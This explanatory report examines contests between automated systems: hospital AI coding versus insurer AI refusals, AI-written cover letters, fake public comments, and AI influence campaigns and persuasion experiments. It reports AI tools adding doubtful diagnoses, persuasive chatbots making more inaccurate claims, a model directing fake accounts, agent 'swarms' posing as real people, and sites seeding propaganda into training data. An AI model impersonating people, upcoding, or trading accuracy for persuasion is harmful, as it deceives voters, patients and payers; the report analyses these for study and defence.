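American hospitals and health insurers dispute bills mostly in writing, and both now use AI to do it. Researchers know more about this contest than about most others between automated systems, but much of the evidence comes from the hospitals and insurers.

### How a hospital gets paid

Most American health plans require *prior authorisation*, which is the insurer's approval of certain treatments and drugs in advance. This may cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, according to *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. But the rules are hard to keep track of. Four large insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedures between them, but all four require it for only 3 percent of those procedures. Each request costs the doctor or hospital $20 to $30 and the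 insurer $40 to $50.

After treatment, the hospital turns its medical notes into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Insurers mostly pay for a hospital stay according to its *diagnosis-related group*, a category of similar cases with a set payment. Many categories have higher-paying tiers for patients with complications or other illnesses, because those patients usually need more care. A *secondary diagnosis*, any condition besides the main reason for the stay, can therefore move a patient into a higher-paying tier even if the hospital did nothing extra for that patient.

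### One claim, step by step

Here is how an invented claim for bowel surgery might go, using the kinds of software now on sale:

1. The hospital's software fills in the insurer's form from the patient's medical record and drafts an explanation of why the patient needs surgery.
2. The insurer's software compares the request with the plan's rules and finds that a scan is missing. The insurer refuses the request.
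3. The hospital's software finds the scan and resubmits the form. The insurer approves the surgery.
4. During the stay, an *ambient scribe* listens to conversations with the patient and drafts the medical notes. Coding software scans the notes and test results, finds a low blood count and suggests adding anaemia to the bill. A member of staff accepts the suggestion.
5. The anaemia moves the stay from a $20,000 tier to a $26,000 tier.
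6. The insurer's software flags the claim because the patient never had a blood transfusion. The insurer pays $20,000. Paying for a less serious case than the hospital billed is called *downcoding*.
7. The hospital's software drafts an appeal that cites the blood test. The insurer either pays the other $6,000 or refuses again.

Nobody disagreed about the surgery, so the missing scan only cost both sides money and made the patient wait. Better software could have caught the problem before the hospital sent the form. The argument over the $6,000 would be harder for software to settle. A blood test can show whether the patient had anaemia, but not whether mild anaemia should add $6,000 to the bill. A patient who pays 10 percent of the bill also owes $600 more if the hospital wins.

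### More messages, uncertain savings

The Peterson institute based its findings on one workshop in January 2026 with senior people from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its report quotes them anonymously. The institute concluded that AI may make prior authorisation cheaper for each organisation that uses it but has not reduced the cost to the system as a whole. It found no evidence yet that the average cost per claim has fallen once the price of the software is included.

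Several participants described "bot wars", in which the two sides' programs automatically message each other, so that each request generates many more messages. One healthcare provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." These accounts are good evidence that bot wars happen, but not of how common they are.

Cheaper rounds save money only if the number of rounds doesn't grow too much. Suppose a round costs the two sides $75 in total and AI cuts that to $30. A request that still takes one round costs $45 less. A request that used to take one round but now takes three costs $90, which is $15 more than before.

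Some of the extra paperwork may be worth having because appeals, unlike the letters in a Tullock contest, can correct errors. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, patients and their doctors appeal only 12 percent of refusals, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. Out of every 1,000 refusals, 880 go unchallenged. People presumably appeal their strongest cases, so most of the 880 may be justified. But if a quarter are mistakes, 220 requests were wrongly refused, and software that drafts appeals could get many of those decisions reversed.

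Some companies are trying to settle approval requests during the patient's visit. If a doctor asks for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the standard is 12, the software can offer to approve 12 immediately and list what the doctor must show to get the rest. This resembles the easy bargaining that Krier and Shahidi's group hope for. The pharmacy company Optum Rx reported that a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic led to 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer refusals due to missing information.

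Those are the company's own figures, and the Peterson institute calls such projects narrow and not yet ready to scale up. From January 2027, a federal rule will require many plans to let doctors' software look up the plans' requirements and receive decisions electronically. That should help with missing documents, but it will not make insurers agree on which treatments are necessary, so the most expensive arguments may continue.

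### What the insurers estimate

The best-known figures on hospitals' use of AI come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that cover about one in three Americans. It published separate estimates in March and September 2026.

The March figures appear in a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, which estimates that more aggressive coding with AI may be linked to about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The release does not explain how the researchers calculated either number. Becker's, in *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*, describes the inpatient figure as a national projection and the outpatient figure as "exposure", which usually means money at risk. HFMA (2026), an association for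 healthcare finance staff, was soon less cautious, reporting that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion in extra spending.

A longer study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), describes the method for hospital stays. The researchers used claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They called a stay complex if its payment category included complications or other illnesses. They then calculated what stays in 2024 and 2025 would have cost if the share of complex cases had remained at its 2022–23 level.

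Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent between 2023 and 2024 in plans with about 62 million members. Wennberg and colleagues attribute 1.8 percentage points of this rise, about a fifth, to coding.

This calculation alone cannot separate coding from illness, because a hospital whose patients really did get sicker would also have more complex cases. The researchers therefore looked for diagnoses that rose without the expected treatment. Their main example is anaemia from blood loss around childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion. They compared hospitals where the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis had grown by more than 30 percent with the rest:

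| Share of maternity stays, spring 2022 to early 2025 | Anaemia diagnosis | Transfusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with fast growth in the diagnosis | 4.0% → 12.3% | 0.8% → 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% → 8.2% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

For every 1,000 maternity stays, the fast-growing hospitals added 83 anaemia diagnoses but only four transfusions. This mismatch has partly innocent explanations. Doctors treat milder anaemia with iron, which the comparison leaves out. These hospitals also began with about half the others' rate of diagnosis, so roughly the first 40 extra diagnoses could be cases that staff used to miss. Catching up cannot explain why their rate then rose so far above the others'.

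An audit gives stronger evidence of wrong codes. At one hospital system, the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. A Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician review a set of maternity cases there and found that fewer than 20 percent met the clinical criteria for anaemia. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and it chose this hospital system for being one of the most extreme in the country.

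### Was AI the cause?

Neither the mismatch nor the audit shows that AI was responsible. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding changed, not by whether they used AI. They link AI to the coding changes by timing, since many hospitals adopted AI scribes and coding software during the same years. They also cite government research that found a steady shift towards more expensive codes between 2014 and 2019, when people did most coding by hand. AI may have sped up an existing trend, or some of the rise may have happened without it.

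A better study would compare how each hospital changed after adopting the software with how similar hospitals that had not yet adopted it changed over the same period. The Peterson institute describes a before-and-after result, but without a comparison group. After a hospital system adopted an AI scribe, visits billed at the highest of five levels rose by 5 percent and those at the next level by 7 percent, which brought in an extra $1,004 per provider per month. The figure comes from a report distributed by Suki, a company that sells AI scribes. Suki and insurers agree that billing rises, which is notable because Suki has a reason to exaggerate its customers' gains and insurers have a reason to exaggerate their own losses.

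The September estimate covers only the association's member companies and only hospital stays. In *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Niasse (2026) reported for Reuters that more complex billing added $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023. About $653 million of that came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial blockage rose by 55 percent and those of excess acid in the body by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not.

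This estimate can't be added to the one from March, because the two overlap in time and the March figures are projections for the whole country. The $942 million is also less alarming per person, at less than $5 a year for each of the association's roughly 100 million members. It could still grow quickly if more hospitals buy the software.

The association's own experts are more cautious than some of the headlines. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute" to the rise and that AI was playing a role, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, said some of the new codes may be correct but thought "technology-enabled upcoding", or billing for more serious conditions than patients have, was more likely. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools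 cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. Different software could explain it, but one hospital may also have hired more coding staff or retrained its doctors.

### The hospitals' reply

Hospitals say their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity*, a fact sheet from August 2026, points to an ageing population and more chronic disease. Simpler procedures have also moved out of hospitals, so the patients still admitted tend to be more seriously ill. New coding guidelines encourage more specific diagnoses too. The association adds that doctors and hospitals are legally responsible for their codes, and that staff still have to check the software's suggestions.

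These explanations fit a gradual rise across many hospitals. In the insurers' study, the share of complex stays rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent at the 90 percent of hospitals with slower growth, and sicker patients could plausibly account for much of that increase. But these explanations do not explain well why anaemia rose eightfold in two years among one hospital system's maternity patients.

As evidence, the hospital association cites a rise of roughly 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which tracks how seriously ill a hospital's patients are. But hospitals' own codes determine the index, so it goes up when software adds diagnoses, and it cannot show whether patients are actually sicker. Records of staffing, intensive care and length of stay would be more useful, because they are harder to change by searching the notes for extra diagnoses. The association does report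 that sicker patients accounted for 19 percent of the growth in hospitals' expenses over the same period.

The association also accuses insurers of using automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical records. Hospitals then have to appeal, and the insurers often reverse their decisions. The association says that insurers describe the same members as sicker when this increases the insurers' income. Medicare pays private plans more for members with more diagnoses. In 2025, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare reported that insurers' upcoding had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. That finding is a good reason to distrust either side's account of the other, though it doesn't show that the hospitals' codes are right.

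### Accurate codes can still raise the bill

Companies that sell coding software say it corrects years of incomplete records (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate, but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

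More thorough coding by AI would cost insurers money even if every code were accurate, because current payments reflect how thoroughly people used to code. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year, half of them complex, might receive $10,000 for a simple stay and $15,000 for a complex one. If its staff notice only 400 of the 500 complex cases, it earns $12 million. If AI finds all 500, the hospital earns $12.5 million for the same care.

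The insurer could get its money back by cutting every payment by 4 percent. That would return the hospital with AI to $12 million and reduce a similar hospital without AI to $11.52 million, although the second hospital had done nothing to cause the cut. The second hospital would then gain $480,000 by buying the software, even though nobody gained when the first hospital lost its advantage.

Something like this may already be happening. The Peterson institute reports that some insurers have responded with broad downcoding and lower payments, and warns that these could hurt hospitals and practices without AI, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent. Workshop participants generally supported lower prices for medical services to offset the rise in billing. Cutting prices only for providers whose coding suddenly becomes more expensive would spare those without AI, but would also penalise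 a provider that had honestly corrected its records.

Insurers expect the contest to raise costs at first. In a June survey, actuaries at 27 health plans ranked AI-enabled billing as the main reason costs would rise in 2027, according to the managed care journal AJMC (2026). Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, also predicted that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but he thought the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

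Both sides also expect to cut their own operating costs. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* cites Reuters figures of nearly $1 billion in savings in 2026 for the insurer UnitedHealth and about $400 million for the hospital company HCA. If those savings are real, the claim that rivals spend more and gain nothing has not held here so far. Patients and employers could still lose, because more expensive billing codes raise both premiums and individual bills.

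### When refusals teach the software

Researchers have measured insurers' tools less than hospitals' tools. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of large insurers in 16 American states, in which 84 percent used AI for some purpose, 37 percent used it for prior authorisation and 44 percent used it for deciding claims. Mello and colleagues say concrete evidence about how well these tools work remains scarce.

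Insurers approve most requests in the end, so software could approve the obvious ones immediately and leave reviewers more time for difficult cases. It could also explain refusals more clearly, since patients often struggle to understand them.

But software trained on an insurer's past decisions may also repeat the insurer's mistakes. Suppose an insurer has wrongly refused a certain scan for years and has rejected most appeals. A hospital's software predicts that new appeals will fail, so the hospital doesn't file them. The refusals stand, and the insurer trains its next model on them as examples of correct decisions. Mello and colleagues warn that such predictions give insurers a reason to keep refusing.

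This loop would be almost the reverse of a bot war. Appeals would fall and both sides would save money, but patients would keep losing scans they were entitled to. A regulator who looked only at the volume of paperwork would think the system was improving. Checking a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed would reveal the problem.

Outsiders would struggle to tell when the insurers have used AI, because fewer than a quarter of them disclose it to doctors and hospitals. One large insurer has about 1,000 AI tools, too many for meaningful oversight. Many plans must have a medical professional review each refusal, but that review can be a formality. Mello and colleagues want insurers to use AI only for straightforward approvals and to give reviewers of difficult cases the full file instead of an AI summary. They accept that this would save less time.

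### When every cover letter is good

A hospital's notes describe something a doctor can check, but a cover letter is often useful because writing a good one takes effort. Before AI, an applicant who read the job description closely and wrote a specific reply showed an employer some combination of ability and interest. Economists call this a *costly signal*. It works only if good candidates are more willing or able to send it than others.

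Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are very able. If 15 of those 20 write tailored letters, and so do 15 of the other 80, then half of the tailored letters come from very able people, compared with only 5 of the 70 generic ones. An employer can quickly find a good shortlist by reading the letters. Once AI writes a tailored letter for everybody, each letter has a one-in-five chance of coming from a very able applicant, so choosing by letter is no better than choosing at random.

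In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this change on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each application fitted the job description. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who had tailored their applications before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before AI, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

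These results come from a simulation, not actual hires. They show the harm from losing the letter as a signal. Employers may replace it with paid trials, tests or more interviews, which would restore some of the information but take up employers' and applicants' time. Some applicants benefit from the change, such as good programmers who write poor English.

The employer loses information, and able applicants lose a way to stand out. This harm differs from the waste in a Tullock contest, since applicants may spend less time on applications than they used to. Shahidi and colleagues predicted that letters that took little effort to write would make it harder to choose the right person, and this study supports that prediction. A better AI writer would not help, because the letters became useless when everyone could produce a good one.

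### Comments that nobody wrote

Government agencies have a similar problem when they ask for the public's opinion. In 2017, the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office investigated and reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

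Both sides had submitted millions of fake comments. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many under the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A 19-year-old college student used software and invented names to submit about 7.7 million against it.

None of this required a language model. But many of the 2017 comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to spot and group. A language model can word each comment differently, which would make comment counts even less reliable as a measure of public opinion.

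The fakes probably had little effect on the decision. The commission said it cared about the substance of comments rather than their number, and it repealed the rules that December. Judging comments by substance protects against a flood of near-identical messages, but it also means that millions of genuine short comments count for little, and staff still have to find the useful comments among all the others.

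### Is a fifth of the regulator's mail written by AI?

About a fifth of submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American regulator for consumer finance, are said to be AI-assisted, which sounds like evidence that this kind of flood has already moved to AI. The figure appears to come from *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that AI had helped to write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the bureau by late 2024.

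The figure therefore counts complaints, not comments on proposed rules. A complaint usually concerns one person's problem with a particular company, such as an error on a credit report, and the bureau passes it to the company for a response. Using AI to write a clearer complaint is different from using it to pose as thousands of voters commenting on a proposed rule.

The estimate is also a share of text, not a count of people. Liang and colleagues compared word frequencies in the complaints with those in human and AI writing, then found the mixture of the two that fitted best. This method works for a large collection of documents, but it cannot show who wrote a given complaint, and heavy editing can hide AI's contribution.

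AI may help people who complain to companies. In *Enhancing Human Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Shin and Kim found that complaints probably written with AI were more likely to win relief from the company. People who use AI may differ from other customers in ways that also help them, but the researchers' experiments supported the idea that AI makes complaints more persuasive. The customer in the $1,000 dispute would be in a similar position if they could produce letters as cheaply as the company does. The advantage may not last if companies respond by automating their refusals.

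### Courts that have to answer

Unlike an agency, which can set aside repetitive comments, a court has to deal with every valid case. Brazil's courts had an enormous backlog long before AI writing tools. In 2018, the country's Supreme Court began developing a program called Victor to sort appeals by legal topic, and many courts have since adopted AI for sorting, summarising or drafting. Lawyers use AI too, which makes it cheaper to prepare a case.

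Brazil's National Council of Justice counted about 39 million new cases in 2024, up from about 35 million the year before. Some of that growth may be due to AI, but the totals don't show which filings AI helped to write, and the number of cases had already been rising. Courts closed about 45 million cases in 2024, so the backlog shrank.

On these figures, Brazil's courts were keeping up, which is better than one would expect from the argument about wasteful arms races. But the figures don't show how well the cases were decided. If a program groups a case under the wrong topic or omits an important fact from its summary, the case still counts as closed, and the person who lost may have to file an appeal to get somebody to read it.

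## Do AI influence campaigns outpace the defences against them?

Influence operations are harder to monitor than public comments to an agency, which arrive at a known place before a known deadline. An operation can post on many platforms at once, under names that look like ordinary people's, and replace any accounts it loses. Defenders can use the same kinds of language models to look for propaganda. Which side is ahead depends more on how many people an operation reaches before someone notices it than on how well the model argues.

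### From botnets to swarms

Older operations relied on *botnets*, groups of fake accounts that people ran by hand or with simple scripts. The accounts often posted similar messages at similar times, which helped platforms find them. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran such an operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

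Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use that example to show the limits of human labour, which they expect AI to remove. They define a malicious *AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they say, adapt to reactions in real time, need little supervision, and can work across platforms. A botnet might post one slogan about a hospital closure 1,000 times. In a swarm, agents posing as a retired nurse and a student would each make the case in their own words, and drop any argument that got a poor response.

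The main danger they describe is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 10 of the 100 residents in an online group oppose a new clinic and 40 fake accounts join them, opposition appears to rise from 10 percent to 36 percent, though no resident has changed their mind. Some residents may then change sides, and their posts make the false consensus more convincing. A crowd's judgement is useful when its members think independently, but 40 accounts run by one operator add only one independent opinion.

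Fake videos have already appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments. Other harms are still projections, including swarms that test millions of messages, drive critics out of public life or weaken trust in elections until a government can postpone one. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and politicians respond, and they describe no real operation with all five features.

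### How far a conversation moves people

The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved their ratings almost 12 points further than a control group's. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, and about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

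Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence helped more. The researchers also trained a program to choose the most convincing of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big AI companies would therefore not stop a determined operator.

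Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Each participant talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. The table shows how far the chatbot moved participants who had favoured the other candidate.

| Election | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
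| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 |

The lower figure for Trump comes from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), and the higher one from a co-author of the study quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of traditional adverts in earlier elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that around a third of the American effect lasted a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but this warning did not protect them.

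AI can also beat experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with people who stood to win up to £1,000. These are the average shifts on British policy issues:

| Persuader | Points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
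| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A swarm that stayed in a community for months might keep renewing the effect, but nobody has tested this.

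Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested AI on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions and donations. The AI also got people to act, but conversations with a lot of information, which change opinions best, worked less well for this.

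### False claims that persuade as well as true ones

The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. In the 2025 British experiments, a model with search access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, but that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

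David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election studies, suspects that a model pushed to give more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the elections, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. But when Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from using facts, the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland.

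None of this evidence shows that lying makes a campaign more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many claims were false (r = 0.05). Campaigns therefore lose little by telling the truth, but careless errors don't make them less persuasive either. This is consistent with the small rise in unsupported claims that El and Zou found after training models to win over audiences.

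### From a paid survey to a crowded feed

The participants in these studies were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk about politics. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's account that much time, and Rand calls getting them to engage at all a high bar. On social media, people can scroll past a post, and they also see replies, jokes, news and posts from the other side.

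Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If a chatbot talks to 1 percent of voters and moves them by 10 points, the average across all voters moves by 0.1 points. An advert that moves people by one point but reaches half of all voters moves the average by 0.5 points. To match the advert, the chatbot would need to talk to 5 percent of voters.

Rivals can also use the same tools. If both parties' chatbots reach the same voters and are equally persuasive, their effects may roughly cancel out, as the argument about wasteful arms races predicts. But the most persuasive chatbots make about 22 claims per conversation, so a voter who talked to one from each side would still hear about 44 claims, about 13 of them inaccurate.

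A campaign could instead try to discredit its rival's chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT, when trying to correct misconceptions about economics, persuaded people less if they thought it was biased. Labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Warning people which side a chatbot favours may therefore protect them better than only telling them that a message is AI-generated. But propagandists could use the same warning against an honest chatbot.

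### What operations have reached

Company reports describe operations that used some of a swarm's methods but reached only small audiences. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for its clients. Claude decided when each account should like, share or comment on real people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. In June 2025, OpenAI described an apparently Russian operation that had used ChatGPT to write about Germany's election. It had fewer than 2,000 subscribers on Telegram and about 27,000 followers on X, some of whom may not have been real.

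Foreign governments' covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold conversations with members of the public, according to *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026), which draws on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. In the experiments, conversations were more persuasive than one-way messages. Russia, China and Iran have also used ChatGPT and Claude to plan whole campaigns, according to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). Drozdiak's sources, some of them anonymous, considered Russia the most aggressive before the American midterm elections of November 2026. It wasn't clear whether any of the three was using chatbots to plan campaigns aimed at those elections.

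In one midterm case, a video falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* calls the video Russia-linked and probably AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. People who had never seen the video could therefore encounter its claims in an answer from a company they trusted. This shows that the story spread, but not that it changed any votes.

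Much of the AI content in the midterms was in ordinary political advertising, which was sometimes deceptive but not covert. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political adverts, had found 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports the project's view that even this is "almost certainly" too low, because AI is hard to detect. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with its own reasons to stress disorder in American elections, but the count comes from an American research group.

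Open Measures' *After the Vote* reported that the election results had raised tensions in political communities but had not led to disruptive activity. Open Measures sells monitoring tools, so it would gain little from playing down the threat. Its finding makes a dramatic AI-driven crisis unlikely, but a small shift in opinion would not have shown up as disruptive activity. Researchers met just before the election to discuss the evidence, and Bode and Groome (2026) write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open.

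### Does a small audience mean a small threat?

Sceptics think the small audiences were predictable. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They expected most additional false stories to go unread because there were already plenty. They thought better fakes would add little because a real photo with a false caption can already deceive people. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive. The British experiments support them on personalisation, and the 2016 Russian operation supports them on reach. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

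The sceptics' argument is weaker for conversations with voters. Before language models, an operator needed a person for every serious discussion, but AI can now hold these discussions cheaply.

A common reply to sceptics is that defenders only measure the operations they catch. Suppose 100 crude operations reach 1,000 people each and ten skilled ones reach 100,000 each. If defenders catch 90 of the crude operations and none of the skilled ones, they can truthfully report that no known operation reached more than 1,000 people, even though the skilled ones reached 1 million of the 1.1 million people affected.

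Detection may be weak. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, as Schroeder and colleagues note, so platforms have less reason to look for them. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies before the midterms. But weak detection doesn't prove that large hidden operations exist, since there would also be no evidence of them if they didn't. Researchers could test for them by asking a random sample of users to record what they see online, then searching the recordings again whenever somebody uncovers a new operation.

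Follower counts also don't measure propaganda aimed at machines. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think it mainly targets the software that collects text for training language models. In a survey that Xinhua cites, only 1 percent of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but about 40 percent of voters had received election details from an AI search summary. An operation with almost no human readers could therefore still influence what voters learn. The sceptics' strongest evidence concerns social media, and it may have little bearing on propaganda that reaches voters through AI.

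### The cost of writing, checking and catching

AI has removed almost all the work of writing, and it has made some checking much easier too. The AI in the 2026 experiments made about 37 factual claims per conversation. At ten minutes a claim, a person would need more than six hours to check them all. But the checking program in the 2025 experiments rated hundreds of thousands of claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84).

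Software checks old claims more easily than new ones. After a man killed six people at a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024, accounts on X falsely named a university student as the attacker. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student faced online abuse for about 14 hours and that a television channel repeated the mistake. Many of the 72,000 posts that mentioned him were attempts to correct the false claim. A web search could not have settled who the attacker was before the police named him, and a correction would still have had to reach the people who had already seen the claim.

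Catching fake accounts is expensive for a different reason, which is that most accounts are genuine. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake. Software that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine accounts would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 999,000 genuine ones. Eleven of every twelve flagged accounts would therefore be genuine. If a person spent five minutes checking each flagged account, the review would take about 45 people working full time for a year. A large platform could pay for one such review, but not for one every week.

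Kim (2025), in *The LLM arms race*, argues that the speed of these attacks is also driving faster defences, such as standards that record where an image came from. Kim, who directs data science at Google, gives no figures to show which side is gaining. Schroeder and colleagues accept that detection and evasion will keep chasing each other, so they want to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible. An operator makes money from a fake account if

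v/q > c

Here v is the account's daily value to the operator, q is the daily chance that the platform removes it, and c is the cost of creating it. If an account costs $1 and is worth 5 cents a day, the platform has to remove more than 5 percent of fake accounts each day to make them unprofitable. If a small sign-up fee raises the cost to $5, the platform only has to remove more than 1 percent a day. Schroeder and colleagues propose such fees, along with ways for people to prove that they are human without giving their names. But a few dollars may not deter a foreign government, and a fee also excludes some genuine users.

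Their other proposals include constant monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that let users hide suspicious posts. Platforms could test their detectors against simulated swarms. An international network of researchers could publish verified reports of attacks, which would help because no single platform sees a whole operation.

### Why honest swarms may not be enough

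Schroeder and colleagues doubt that using AI to spread corrections would offset its use to spread lies. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty, which manipulators are free to exploit. Honest campaigners have fewer methods available because they should not pose as other people or deceive their audience.

The persuasion experiments suggest that this handicap mainly affects reach. Once a conversation has begun, politeness and evidence work well, and inventing facts doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive. An honest chatbot may therefore struggle to attract people but still persuade those who stay. It would be better suited to a public service that voters choose to consult than to a social media feed where it has to compete for attention.

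Defensive AI agents could also damage the discussions they are meant to protect, because real people may leave if both sides flood a discussion with posts. Schroeder and colleagues would let defensive agents act only where somebody has verified an attack, and would require them to label everything they post. They also want independent oversight and public rules on what counts as manipulation. Even with these limits, they call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use the same agents against its critics.

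### Automated defence and its limits

Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work for Dutch and Australian defence research organisations, think some automation is unavoidable because people cannot keep up with the volume. They held two workshops with ten experts and rated the dangers of each kind of defence:

| Defence | Risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hostile accounts and posts | High | Accusing innocent people, especially minorities |
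| Banning users or removing posts | High | Restricting genuine speech |
| Counterattacking to deter an enemy | High | Harming civilians |
| Limiting the spread of harmful posts | Medium | Bias against vulnerable groups |
| Teaching people to spot manipulation | Medium | Becoming manipulative itself |

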